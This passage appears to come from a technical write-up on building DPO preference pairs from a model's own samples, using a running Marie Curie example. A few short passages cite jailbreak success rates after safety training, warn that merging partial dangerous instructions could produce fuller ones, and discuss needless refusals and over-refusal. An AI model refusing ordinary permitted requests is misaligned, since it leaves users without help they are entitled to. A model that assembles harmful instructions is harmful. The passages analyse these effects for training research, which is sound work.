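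The frequency rule depends on mistakes being scattered. As Prasad and colleagues explain, a model's errors are often random, so different wrong solutions seldom arrive at the same answer. A policy that is right only 40% of the time can still usually give the correct answer the most votes if its mistakes are spread over many different answers. But if the other 60% of its responses all give the same false answer, drawing more samples makes the wrong order more likely. The correct answer then wins the vote in only 17% of sets of ten samples, and in under 2% of sets of a hundred.

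Factual questions carry this risk because a widespread misconception can make the policy repeat the same false answer. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Alignment for Factuality*, tested the frequency rule on TruthfulQA, a benchmark for how much models repeat common human falsehoods. They grouped samples by meaning with an entailment-based method, preferred the responses in the largest category to all the others, and trained two models on the resulting pairs.

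The share of truthful answers rose from 30.4% to 33.3% for LLaMA-7B but fell from 50.4% to 44.4% for LLaMA2-7B. LLaMA2-7B still improved on the benchmark's combined measure of truth and informativeness, from 39.0% to 42.3%, because its share of informative answers rose from 88.2% to 97.8%. This result is the most relevant here to the Curie question, since the experiment ordered semantic categories by size on factual questions. It suggests that the gains in maths from counting votes don't carry over reliably to factual questions.

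### Average similarity for open-ended text

Counting also fails when no two responses match closely enough to share a vote, as with translations and summaries. Jiang and colleagues replaced exact matches with similarity between embeddings. Each response receives the score

$$S(y_j) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \neq j} \cos(e_j, e_i),$$

where $e_j$ is the embedding of response $y_j$, $n$ is the number of responses in the comparison, and the cosine is close to 1 for texts with very similar embeddings. The response with the highest average similarity becomes the chosen one, and the response with the lowest becomes the rejected one.

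Six Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters generated 64 responses per prompt, and each model was then trained with DPO. The tasks were translating four languages into English and summarising news or medical abstracts. The trained models beat their starting versions on almost every measure, though often by little. On French translation, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, rose from 13.6 to 20.3 for the smallest Qwen model but only from 24.3 to 24.7 for the largest Llama model.

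When that Llama model instead scored its own translations out of five to build the pairs, its BLEU score fell to 11.5. A third method, which labelled the responses the model was most certain of as preferred, sometimes did better than similarity but was much less stable. Building pairs by similarity took about 0.1% to 5% as long as the other two methods.

Jiang and colleagues first grouped the responses by embedding and kept only the largest group, so the chosen and rejected responses they selected by average similarity came from the same category. The success of average similarity is therefore evidence for ranking responses within a category. They also tested ranking categories by size on the same kind of open-ended text, taking the chosen response from the largest group and the rejected response from the smallest, and the results were significantly worse.

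A developer could still order categories by average similarity, but this would often resemble counting. Suppose that in the original Curie example two answers in the same category have a similarity of 0.95, a correct and a false answer have a similarity of 0.90, and the refusal has a similarity of 0.40 to everything else. Each correct answer then scores $(5 \times 0.95 + 3 \times 0.90 + 0.40)/10 = 0.785$, each false answer scores 0.770, and the refusal scores 0.360. The refusal scores far below the rest, but the correct and false answers differ by only 0.015. If the counts of correct and false answers were reversed, each false answer would score 0.785 and each correct answer 0.770.

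Average similarity is most useful when good responses resemble one another and bad ones differ both from them and from each other. This is plausible for translation, where mistakes and off-topic text make a response less similar to the rest. But an answer to a factual question can be typical and still false, and an unusually good response to a creative request may be very different from the others.

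### The model's own judgement

A model can also judge its responses directly, which gives a minority answer some chance of winning. In the self-rewarding method described earlier, Yuan and colleagues average three scores out of five. Whole-number scores are rather coarse, and a small model may give the same score to a good response and a bad one. Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *IPO*, instead ask the model whether a response is suitable and compare the probabilities of its first word being "Yes" or "No":

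$$p'_{\text{yes}} = \frac{p_{\text{yes}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}.$$

Implicit Preference Optimization chooses the response with the highest value and rejects the one with the lowest. In one example, a correct program for computing Fibonacci numbers received a value of 0.67 and an incorrect one received 0.35.

They compared the two ways of scoring on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs with known preferences. Qwen-2.5-7B put the better response first in 77.7% of cases with the "Yes" probability and in 49.8% with scores out of five. For Llama-3.2-1B, the figures were 71.5% and 24.4%. Ties were common and counted as failures, so the low figures don't mean that these models usually preferred the worse response. Yuan and colleagues also used a much larger model that had already learned to judge from examples.

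The "Yes" probability was unreliable in some areas. On maths pairs, accuracy was 96.2% for Mistral-7B but 46.3% for Qwen-2.5-3B, which is worse than guessing. Models built for maths also judged poorly, perhaps because their training emphasised long reasoning over one-word answers. It therefore makes sense to test a model as a judge on the kind of question the training prompts will contain.

Garg and colleagues then used the method for training. Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote four responses to each of 4,000 prompts and ranked them by "Yes" probability. DPO on these rankings raised its average score over five benchmarks from 50.8 to 54.4. (The published table gives the starting average as 53.5, but its five entries average 50.8.) The average after training was 53.1 when a separate reward model ranked the responses and 48.0 when they were ranked by scores out of five. A 1-billion-parameter Llama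 model also improved, though less than with the reward model. Each result comes from a single run on 500 questions per benchmark, so small differences may be due to chance.

For factual questions, Zhang and colleagues ask the model whether a proposed answer is true or false. The score of an answer $a$ to a question $q$ is the probability the model assigns to "true", $p(\text{True} \mid q, a)$. For a biography, GPT-3.5 splits the text into claims, and the score is the average of the claims' scores. The highest-scoring responses become the chosen ones and the rest are rejected.

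On TruthfulQA, this rule raised LLaMA-7B's share of truthful answers from 30.4% to 42.9%, a much larger gain than under the frequency rule. For LLaMA2-7B, however, the share fell from 50.4% to 44.5%, almost the same loss as under the frequency rule. Poor judging may explain part of this drop. LLaMA2-7B scored a correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one only 51% of the time on TruthfulQA questions, barely better than chance, compared with 80% on common-sense questions.

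Zhang and colleagues improved the judge by training it on more than 82,000 prompts for which they had correct answers. With this judge, the share of truthful answers reached 47.4% for LLaMA-7B and 55.1% for LLaMA2-7B. The share of accurate claims in LLaMA2-7B's biographies also rose, from 40.5% to 46.5%. With this training, the method was no longer independent of outside labels, although none of those labels concerned the benchmark questions.

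Self-judgement helps when a model recognises a true answer more reliably than it produces one. In the reversed Curie example, the policy might write the false answer six times out of ten but still give the correct answer a higher probability of being true. If it has learned the false answer as a fact, both rules are likely to fail. A model may also favour its own text for reasons unrelated to quality, and repeated training can reinforce this bias.

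One cautious approach is to average the judgement over several members of each category and keep only prompts where the larger category also scores higher. This would remove some mistakes that affect only one of the rules, but it would also discard cases where the minority answer is right and the model scores it higher. None of these experiments tested the two rules together.

### Adding known answers

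Some prompts have a reliable answer in a textbook, database or existing dataset, so Prasad and colleagues tested a mixed version of ScPO. When they had the correct answer, they chose a correct response, rejected an incorrect one and gave the pair full weight. When they didn't, they used votes. After two rounds, the mixed version reached 66.6% on GSM8K, compared with 64.3% using known answers alone. The difference on MATH was negligible (20.5% compared with 20.3%).

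For the Curie question, one reference entry listing her Nobel Prizes in physics in 1903 and chemistry in 1911 would be enough to rank the correct category first, even if only three of the ten samples belonged to it.

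## Summarising a category into one response

After a reference entry or another ordering rule has ranked the correct Curie answers first, the preferred category still contains six responses, but a preference pair uses only one preferred response. The policy summarises the six into one, and the result depends heavily on the instruction, because "summarise" can mean keeping only what the answers share, keeping everything they contain, or improving on all of them.

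### What goes into the prompt

The summariser needs the user's question, the responses from one category and an instruction. In *Thomson* (2026), a report on the continual training of large models, the prompts for a similar merging step contain the sampled responses in shuffled order and the whole conversation, including the system prompt and any earlier turns. Shuffling guards against a bias towards whichever response comes first. In *Atomic Self-Consistency for Better Long Form Generations* (Thirukovalluru, Huang and Dhingra, 2024), a model asked to pick the most consistent response from a list picked the first one most of the time.

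The summary must also read as an answer to the user, not as a report on the samples. According to *Thomson*, phrases such as "combining the best of both responses" appear in the text unless the prompt forbids references to the samples. DPO would make such phrases in a chosen response more probable, and the trained policy might begin to mention responses that the user never saw. The prompts also tell the model to follow only the formatting rules in the user's request, because it otherwise copies the formatting of the samples.

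Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, go a little further in a prompt they wrote for Gemini 2.0 Flash. It asks for the same format and wording as the individual answers, as though the summary were one of them. This should keep the summary closer to what the policy would write on its own. With these points combined, a prompt for the six Curie answers might read as follows:

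> Here is a question, followed by six answers to it. Write one answer to the question. Include only what appears in at least four of the six, and match their style and approximate length. Do not correct or add any facts. Reply directly to the question and do not mention the six answers.

A long list of responses can be too much for a small model. In *LLMs Can Generate a Better Answer by Aggregating Their Own Responses*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2025) varied how many responses a model merged on MATH problems. Llama 3 8B did best with five and slightly worse with more, while GPT-4o mini kept improving. A developer with a small policy and a large category could therefore give the summariser five responses chosen at random from the category.

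### The current policy or a frozen copy

The summariser can be the current policy or a frozen copy from before training. If the developer builds all the pairs before training, the two are the same model. They differ only when training runs in rounds, with new samples and summaries each time. The current policy may then get better at summarising as it gets better at answering. It may also get worse at following a summarising instruction, since the pairs train it only to answer users directly.

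A frozen copy of the model keeps the summarising step constant, so any systematic change in the summaries comes from the samples. Jayalath and colleagues used a frozen copy for their merging step. DPO already needs a frozen reference model, which can also write the summaries.

There is some evidence that one model can learn both to answer questions and to merge answers. In *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-1.7B to merge eight solutions to a maths problem into one. They trained another copy both to solve problems and to merge solutions. On four sets of contest problems, its merged solutions scored within two percentage points of those from the copy trained only to merge. But it practised merging throughout its training, on problems with known answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model keeps the skill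 when it is trained only to answer.

### Consensus, union and correction

The possible meanings of "summarise" are easier to compare claim by claim. In a category $C$ of $|C|$ responses, the share of responses that make a claim $c$ is

$$f(c) = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{y \in C} \mathbf{1}\big[\,y \text{ states } c\,\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if response $y$ makes the claim and 0 otherwise. A consensus summary keeps the claim if $f(c) > \theta$, and setting the threshold $\theta$ to 0.5 keeps the claims that most responses make. A union keeps every claim with $f(c) > 0$. A corrective synthesis has no threshold, because the model may drop a claim that every response makes or add one that none of them does.

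Suppose that all six correct Curie answers give both prizes, four add that she shared the 1903 prize with Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel, and one wrongly gives her birthplace as Paris instead of Warsaw.

| Claim | Share of answers | Consensus ($\theta = 0.5$) | Union | Corrective synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics in 1903, chemistry in 1911 | 6 of 6 | Kept | Kept | Probably kept |
| Shared the 1903 prize with Pierre Curie and Becquerel | 4 of 6 | Kept | Kept | Probably kept |
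| Born in Paris | 1 of 6 | Dropped | Kept | Dropped, changed to Warsaw, or kept |

The consensus summary is accurate here and more informative than the two plainest answers. The union includes one answer's mistake, worded with as much certainty as the prizes. Corrective synthesis could produce the best text, with the right birthplace, but only if the policy detects the mistake and can supply the correct city. Because this method lets the policy change details, it could also replace a correct detail with a false one.

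The difference between consensus and union grows with the number of responses. If a claim appears independently in 20% of the policy's responses, a union of six responses includes it 74% of the time and a consensus summary includes it 2% of the time. This helps remove false claims, but it removes equally rare true details just as often. Raising the threshold to 0.75 would also remove the shared prize from the Curie summary. The rule is coarse in small categories, since a claim must appear in two of three responses, or in both when there are only two.

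The prompt above leaves the counting to the summariser, which may get it wrong. Kirchhof and colleagues had Gemini sort sampled answers into groups but counted the members of each group in code, because this was more accurate. A developer could similarly split the responses into claims, group the matching ones, count each group in code, discard the rare claims and ask the policy only to write up the rest.

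### Filtering claims by frequency

Atomic Self-Consistency, the method that Thirukovalluru and colleagues propose, works in this way:

1. Draw 50 responses to a question and split them into sentences.
2. Group the sentences by the similarity of their embeddings.
3. Discard every group with fewer members than a set threshold.
4. Give the longest sentence from each remaining group to the same model, which combines them into one answer.

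They tested it on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions whose answers need several facts. With ChatGPT, the merged answers contained 44.1% of the short reference answers. Ordinary responses contained 37.1%, and the response that had most in common with the others contained 39.1%. With Llama 2 70B, the figures were 38.8%, 28.7% and 33.2%. The merged ChatGPT answers were nearly twice as long as ordinary ones, which helps on this measure, but the longest of the 50 responses contained only 37.8%.

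The consensus rule explains only part of these gains. The merging prompt also told the model to add any missing details, so merging was partly a correction step. When Thirukovalluru and colleagues merged the same number of randomly chosen groups, the ASQA score was still 42.6%, so most of the benefit seems to have come from drawing on many responses.

QAMPARI, whose questions have lists as answers, provides a cleaner test of the threshold because the method returned the items that appeared often enough without having a model rewrite them. For ChatGPT, 23.0% of the returned items were correct, and they covered 20.5% of the reference list, compared with 21.4% and 13.8% for an ordinary response. When the items came from random groups, only 11.9% were correct, so how often an item recurred helped indicate whether it was correct.

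Thirukovalluru and colleagues also tried a much looser rule that kept any item supported by at least one retrieved Wikipedia passage. It returned about 41 items per question instead of 7 and covered 29.8% of the reference list, but only 13.4% of its items were correct. A true union would have no such check, so an even larger share of its items would probably be wrong.

Unions are still used for some tasks. *Cost-Pragmatic Quality Gating and Selection-Fusion Multi-Model Combiners for BioASQ* (2026) describes an entry in a biomedical question-answering contest that pools the answers of different models when the question asks for a short fact or a list, but uses one model's answer unchanged when it asks for a summary. Using a union as the chosen response seems hard to justify unless its claims have already been checked, because DPO raises the probability of the whole text, including any errors.

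### Letting the model correct what it reads

Most experiments on merging use a corrective instruction. In Li and colleagues' version, Generative Self-Aggregation, the model answers a question three times, then reads its answers and writes a fourth. For open-ended chat, the prompt asks it to review the responses and "generate a better response". Li and colleagues compared this with showing the model three of its answers and asking it to choose the best. Both methods call the model four times, so they require similar computation.

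| Test | Llama 3 8B, chosen | Llama 3 8B, merged | GPT-4o mini, chosen | GPT-4o mini, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 31.3% | 32.5% | 76.8% | 78.3% |
| GPQA | 33.3% | 35.0% | 38.4% | 42.2% |
| MBPP (programming) | 53.2% | 55.2% | 72.6% | 74.2% |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 29.1% | 29.3% | 50.2% | 55.9% |

Across four models and up to eight tests each, merging scored higher than choosing in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. Several of the margins are small enough to be due to chance. Choosing was also a weak baseline, since on GPQA GPT-4o mini did worse when it chose among three answers than when it gave a single answer at temperature 0, which scored 41.1%. Even so, the results are consistent enough to suggest that these models write a good answer from several samples more reliably than they recognise a good one among them.

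Li and colleagues then sorted the GPQA and MBPP questions by how many of Llama 3's three answers were correct. Merging had its clearest advantage when only one was correct. It also produced some correct answers when all three samples were wrong. Some of these may have been lucky guesses on GPQA, which is a multiple-choice test, but guessing does not explain the correct programs in MBPP.

Zhao and colleagues give a worked example of the same kind. The task was to find the area of a region in the form $a\sqrt{b}$ and then give $a + b$. The sampled solutions were all wrong, with answers including 15, 28 and 508. The model that had learned to merge solutions checked them, derived an area of $507\sqrt{3}$ and correctly answered 510. In its reasoning, it nearly switched to 508 because one of the samples had given that answer.

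A corrective prompt was less dependable when the model had no special training. Zhao and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B eight of its own solutions to merge and compared the result with a majority vote. On problems from AIME 2024, an American school mathematics contest, voting scored 67.9% and merging 63.6%. Voting also scored slightly higher on the 2025 contest, while merging scored slightly higher on two others. After being trained to merge, the model scored 3 to 5 points higher than voting on all four contests, but the training required about 40,000 problems with known answers, which the five-step procedure is meant to avoid.

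The trained model improved most on voting when few of the eight solutions agreed, and did no better than voting when most of them agreed. This limits what correction can offer in the five-step procedure, where every response in a category already gives the same central answer. Correction might still improve the explanation or fix a wrong detail, such as Curie's birthplace. For the preferred category, though, a consensus instruction loses little of that benefit and is less likely to introduce errors.

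### Whether the summary matches the samples

A developer might hope to avoid the cost of sampling by asking the policy to summarise the answers it would usually give. Kirchhof and colleagues tested whether models can do this. Their measure, SelfReflect, checks whether a summary carries the same information as a set of samples. It takes a fresh answer from the model, hides one word and has a second model predict that word twice, once after reading 50 samples and once after reading only the summary. The score is the average distance between the two predictions:

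$$\text{SelfReflect} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,W\big(p_J(b_i \mid q, s, b_{-i}),\; p_J(b_i \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{50}, b_{-i})\big)\Big]$$

- $q$ is the question, $s$ the summary, and $a_1, \dots, a_{50}$ the samples.
- $b_i$ is the hidden word and $b_{-i}$ the rest of the fresh answer.
- $p_J$ gives the second model's probabilities for the hidden word.
- $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one prediction into the other.
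- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over questions, fresh answers and hidden words.

A lower score is better, and a score of 0 would mean the summary was as informative as the samples. Kirchhof and colleagues tested 16 ordinary chat models on 3,000 factual questions from three datasets. Each model gave a single answer, described its possible answers without seeing any samples, did so again after reasoning step by step, and summarised 10 or 20 of its own samples. The table gives scores in thousandths for four of the models.

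| Model | Single answer | Description without samples | Same, after reasoning | Summary of 10 samples | Summary of 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 96 | 95 | 94 | 96 | 96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96 | 99 | 101 | 91 | 90 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 85 | 84 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 97 | 96 |

Without samples, most models described their own answers no better than a single answer did, and often worse. Reasoning did not help much because the models tended to invent alternatives. In 36% of cases, Qwen2.5-72B's description named several possible answers although its samples all gave the same one. With 20 samples, every model except the smallest described its answers better than a single answer did. Qwen2.5-72B scored slightly better than people who summarised its samples by hand (88 compared with 90).

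The sampling step is therefore necessary, and a policy of moderate size can summarise what it reads fairly faithfully. The half-billion-parameter model gained nothing from its samples, so a very small policy may be unable to do this. These summaries covered all of a model's answers, often with phrases such as "most likely" and "could also be", whereas a summary target covers one category and should normally give one answer. SelfReflect also measures agreement with the samples rather than truth, so a perfect summary of the three false Curie answers could score well and still be false.

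One of the tests used to validate SelfReflect comes closer to summarising a single category. Kirchhof and colleagues compared detailed and shortened summaries for questions where all the sampled answers agreed but differed in detail. SelfReflect gave the detailed summary a better score 98% of the time, while a language model asked to rate the summaries directly did so only 65% of the time. Asking a model for ratings is therefore not a reliable way to check whether summaries are losing details.

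### Summarising bad responses

The rejected response, by contrast, has to stay bad in the way that the policy's own responses are bad. No published experiment appears to have summarised a group of bad responses and trained a model to reject the summary. Prasad and colleagues, Liu and colleagues and the other groups that built pairs from samples all used an existing response as the rejected one. The only evidence about summarising bad responses comes from experiments designed to produce good answers.

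Those experiments suggest that the summariser may correct the mistakes it reads. A corrective prompt encourages this, and both Li and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues count it as a success when the model produces a correct answer from wrong ones. If the summariser corrected the three Curie answers that give physics for both prizes, both responses in the pair would be correct, and DPO would lower the probability of one of them. The same could happen with refusals. Given three needless refusals to explain how to kill a process on a Linux computer, a model instructed to write a correct and complete answer might explain how to do it, and the rejected response would then be what the developer wanted the policy to say.

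The obvious remedy is to tell the model not to correct the answers. Kirchhof and colleagues did this in their prompt for Gemini, warning that the answers may contain factual errors and instructing the model to report them as they stand. They used the prompt to produce reference summaries for testing SelfReflect, not to measure how often a model follows that instruction when it can produce the right answer. As a simple safeguard, the developer can repeat the entailment test from the sorting step on the finished summary. If the summary of the false Curie answers no longer matches its original category, or matches the correct one, the developer can discard it.

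A union, by contrast, can concentrate the faults. Suppose that besides the mistake about the second prize, the policy makes five other errors, each independently in 20% of its answers. On average, a single false answer then contains one of these five errors, a union of three false answers contains 2.4, and a consensus summary contains 0.5. The consensus summary keeps the error that defines the category and drops most of the rest, which gives the policy a clearer contrast to learn from. The union is worse than a typical false answer, and Liu and colleagues found that training suffers when rejected responses are too obviously bad.

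The policy would also hardly ever write a text that collects rare errors. Under the same assumptions, it would make any three particular errors together in only 0.8% of its answers, so teaching it to avoid the combination would gain little. Combining responses is a more serious concern with dangerous requests, because a summary of several partial sets of instructions could be more complete than any of the originals. A policy with some safety training might also refuse to write the summary. If nobody noticed, that refusal would become the rejected response, and training on the pair would make the policy less likely to refuse.

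Until someone tests summaries of bad responses, the more cautious choice is to summarise only the preferred category and use an existing sample as the rejected response. That sample could be the one whose embedding is nearest the centre of its category, the rule Jin and colleagues mostly used. Using an existing sample prevents the summariser from improving the rejected response, but it also pairs a polished summary with a raw sample, so the two may differ in length and style as well as correctness.

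## Building the pair and training on it

Suppose the summary of the six correct Curie answers reads: "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903, shared with Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel, and the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911." The developer now needs a rejected response to pair with it. This could be a raw sample from the false category, such as "Physics, both times! 1903 and then 1911," or a summary of that category, such as "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and again in 1911." The developer could also skip the summaries and pair a correct sample with a false one.

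All three pairs contain the same factual contrast, but their texts also differ in other ways. The summary and the raw sample differ in length, tone and sentence structure. The two summaries read alike, apart from the extra detail in the correct one. Two raw samples may differ a lot in style, but either style can appear in the preferred or the rejected response, so most of these differences should cancel out over many prompts.

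The DPO loss does not distinguish differences in style from differences in factual content. If every chosen response is a summary and every rejected one is a raw sample, the policy can lower the loss on all the pairs by learning the summariser's style, while learning a single fact, such as the subject of Curie's second Nobel Prize, lowers it on only one pair. Suppose that style alone moves the two log-ratios 20 apart. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin becomes 2, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.127, and the pair's weight in the gradient falls from 0.5 to 0.12. The pair then has little further effect on training, even if the policy hasn't learned the fact.

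### When the source gives away the label

No published experiment appears to have measured this shortcut for summaries of semantic categories, but there is evidence from pairs whose responses come from different models. *DCRM* (Huang and Goyal, 2025) took one response from Gemma-2-9B and one from Mistral-7B for each of 60,000 prompts. In one dataset, a reward model chose the better response. In another, Gemma's response was always chosen because Gemma is the stronger model. Both datasets contained the same texts, and their labels differed on only about 30% of the pairs.

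LLaMA-3.2-1B started with a win rate of 14.2% on AlpacaEval, corrected for response length. Training on the reward model's labels raised this to 20.0%, while training on the fixed labels lowered it to 10.3%. Training on pairs of the model's own samples, ranked by the same reward model, raised it to 22.8%. For LLaMA-2-7B, training on the fixed labels raised the win rate slightly, from 12.6% to 13.3%.

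Wrong labels explain some of the damage, but probably not all. If the reward model is reasonably accurate, the fixed rule was right on about 70% of pairs, so training on them should still have helped a little. Huang and Goyal also found consistent differences in style between the two sources, such as more emojis in the chosen responses, and the trained model reproduced them. A dataset that always pairs a summary with a raw sample has the same structure, because the source of each text determines its label.

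In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a much larger effect in safety training. They trained six models with DPO on the same 10,000 safety prompts and varied only the source of the responses. They tried 100 jailbreak prompts on each model and had GPT-4o judge the results. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, so lower is better.

| Model | Own samples, ranked by a reward model | GPT-4o's response chosen, own sample rejected | Responses from 11 models, ranked by a reward model | Original human-labelled pairs |
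|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10% | 53% | 25% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16% | 56% | 30% | 27% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 1% | 30% | 4% | 4% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 3% | 52% | 5% | 25% |
| Qwen2-7B | 27% | 66% | 30% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29% | 66% | 39% | 41% |

Training on a model's own samples gave the safest result for every model, and training on GPT-4o's responses did far worse. A cruder keyword-based measure gives the same order for five of the six models but slightly reverses it for Llama-2-7B (66% for own samples, 64% for GPT-4o's). The source of the responses made little difference on five general benchmarks. The experiment supports using self-generated text, but it isn't evidence for self-generated labels because an external reward model still ranked the model's own samples.

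When GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses, the training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, as it would if the policy had found an easy cue. A linear classifier could also separate GPT-4o's responses from the model's own with hardly any errors, whereas the chosen and rejected responses overlapped when the model wrote both. Across the models and datasets, the safest results came from pairs that the classifier could separate moderately well. In pairs that it could barely separate, the two responses may have differed too little in safety for the policy to learn much from them.

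It isn't clear what the cue was. Wang and colleagues looked for it in pairs made of a human-preferred response from the original dataset and a model's own sample. With these pairs, 51% of attacks succeeded. Matching the average lengths of the two sides changed this to 49%, removing stray formatting marks changed it to 60%, and keeping only pairs whose responses were equally relevant to the prompt changed it to 53%. Matching a summary and a sample on length alone may therefore not be enough to remove the cue.

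Summaries and samples come from the same model, so they should differ less than texts from GPT-4o and a 7-billion-parameter model do. A developer can measure the difference by training a linear classifier to tell summaries from raw samples within the same category. Both texts give the same answer, so the classifier can use little except form. If it is nearly always right, pairing summaries with raw samples gives the policy a strong cue unrelated to correctness.

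### A summary against the samples it came from

A difference in form between the chosen and rejected responses can also be useful. In *Correct Reasoning Paths Visit Shared Decision Pivots*, Cho, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models to prefer a condensed text to the samples it summarises. Their method, ROMA, samples several reasoning paths for each question from the policy (usually Qwen3-0.6B) and keeps those that reach the known answer. If none does, the policy tries again after seeing the answer. A copy of the policy, fine-tuned on the training questions, then merges the successful paths into one short explanation, which must still lead the policy to the right answer. The short explanation becomes the chosen response, and the successful paths become the rejected ones.

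Cho and colleagues report better accuracy than other self-training methods on logic, medical and mathematics questions. Since the rejected responses also reached the correct answer, the improvement had to come from how the reasoning was written or from mistakes in the intermediate steps. They argue that the two texts in each pair differ mainly at the decisive steps, so DPO strengthens those steps specifically. This seems too simple, because a condensed explanation also differs from the original in length and most of its wording.

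The result implies that a contrast between summary and sample can change a policy even when both answers are right, so improvement after training on the first kind of Curie pair wouldn't show that the policy had learned the facts. ROMA also did better when the short explanations came from the copy fine-tuned using known answers than when they came from the unmodified policy. The five-step procedure may therefore produce less useful targets if the policy summarises without such help.

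Pairing two summaries is the obvious way to remove the difference in form, provided that the false summary passes the entailment check described earlier. A developer could instead have the policy rewrite a single false sample under the same style instructions and then apply the same check, which would keep one real mistake rather than combine several. A third option is to make a summary the chosen response in some pairs and the rejected response in others, so that the source of a text would no longer predict its label. No published work has tested any of these remedies on category summaries.

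### How bad the rejected response should be

If the rejected response is a raw sample, the developer still has to choose which one. *Finding the Sweet Spot* tested this by drawing 200 samples per prompt and scoring them with a reward model. It kept the highest- and lowest-scoring samples, along with those closest to the mean score and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. These seven samples make 21 pairings, and the experiment trained four models on each pairing. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 when the highest-scoring sample was the chosen response.

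| Score of the rejected response | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of 200 | 16.8% | 43.1% | 15.9% | 33.5% |
| Two standard deviations below the mean | 19.1% | 48.1% | 19.6% | 34.2% |
| One below | 18.6% | 47.8% | 17.3% | 31.7% |
| The mean | 17.8% | 47.7% | 17.3% | 28.9% |
| One above | 17.6% | 38.1% | 16.1% | 23.3% |
| Two above | 10.6% | 25.9% | 8.0% | 19.8% |

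Training worked best when the rejected response was clearly bad but not the worst sample. Rejecting the worst sample gave the lowest training loss but not the best model, which again suggests that the policy was using an easy cue. Rejecting an average sample barely lowered the score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct but lowered that of Mistral-7B-Instruct by about five points.

These scores rank all the samples for a prompt together, whereas the five-step procedure takes the rejected response from a worse category. A typical member of a false category may already score well below the overall mean, so the sample nearest the centre of that category is a reasonable choice.

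*Finding the Sweet Spot* recommends that developers with fewer samples reject the worst of five random samples, as a substitute for the point two standard deviations below the mean. If the scores are normally distributed, the worst of five is on average only 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, but it still seems to work well, judging by the table. With the best of 400 samples as the chosen response, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 49.1% when the rejected response was the worst of five and 42.0% when it was the worst of all 400. Improving the chosen response therefore helps as long as the rejected one doesn't also become more extreme. A good summary might help in the same way.

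### Pairs that are too alike

Two summaries by the same writer avoid the difference in style but may be too similar. Choi, Chae and colleagues (2024) gave an early warning of this in *Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback*. They trained models to summarise documents rather than a policy's own answers. They generated each chosen response with beam search, which follows several likely continuations and keeps the most probable text, and each rejected response with random sampling.

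They also tried other pairings with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on Reddit posts. AlignScore measures how well a summary agrees with its source, and ROUGE-L measures how much the summary overlaps with a reference summary.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | AlignScore | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | | 89.2 | 26.7 |
| Beam search | Sampled at temperature 5 | 91.6 | 26.1 |
| Sampled at temperature 5 | Beam search | 87.6 | 27.2 |
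| Beam search | Most probable word at each step | 52.0 | 0.9 |

Training the model to prefer the bad samples harmed it slightly, but training it on pairs of similar texts ruined it. The texts in those pairs had a ROUGE-L overlap of 43, compared with 7 for the successful pairing. Choi and colleagues suggest that the similarity confused the model.

A possible mechanism is that the DPO loss depends on the gap between the two log-ratios, so it can fall even if both texts become less probable. If the chosen response's log-ratio drops to −5 and the rejected one's to −15, the margin with $\beta = 0.1$ is 1 and the loss is 0.313, which is lower than at the start. But the policy now gives the chosen text less than a hundredth of its original probability. When two texts share most of their words, lowering the probability of one can easily lower the probability of the other.

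The collapse occurred with one model on one dataset, with a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ and $\beta = 0.5$, so gentler training might have avoided it. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, training on pairs with small score differences improved the policies little but made none of them worse than it was before training. Huang and Goyal even found that datasets with more similar pairs tended to produce better models, with a correlation of −0.51 between the number of word-level edits separating the two responses and the improvement on AlpacaEval.

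These results are compatible if similar wording helps only when the remaining difference matters. Huang and Goyal express this idea in a score for each pair:

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}$$

- $r_\Delta$ is the reward model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function.
- $e_\Delta$ is the number of token edits needed to turn one response into the other, where a token is a word or part of a word.
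- $p_\Delta$ is the absolute difference between the two responses' log-probabilities under the reference model.

The score is high when a small change in the text makes a large difference in quality. Its correlation with improvement was 0.59, higher than that of any of its three parts alone. The two Curie summaries would probably score high, since they differ in little besides the second prize and one added detail. A developer without a reward model can't compute the numerator, but can still compute the edit distance and the log-probability gap from just the texts and the policy.

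### Whether the policy would write the summary

A chosen response can be correct and well written but so unlike the policy's usual output that training on it harms the policy. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, had this problem when training a 1.9-billion-parameter chat model at Bilibili, a Chinese video company. They tried two ways of teaching the model to refuse dangerous requests. In one, people wrote the chosen refusals. In the other, the model wrote them, using a system prompt with an instruction to refuse. Both methods used the model's ordinary response as the rejected one.

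The model assigned low probability to the human-written refusals. Training on them made it refuse too often and forget some of what it had learned, while training on its own refusals caused neither problem. The paper gives no figures for this comparison, and the difference may have another explanation. In the published example, the human refusal is a generic apology that would fit any question, while the model's own refusal names the computer virus the user asked about. A model could easily learn to give the generic apology to every question.

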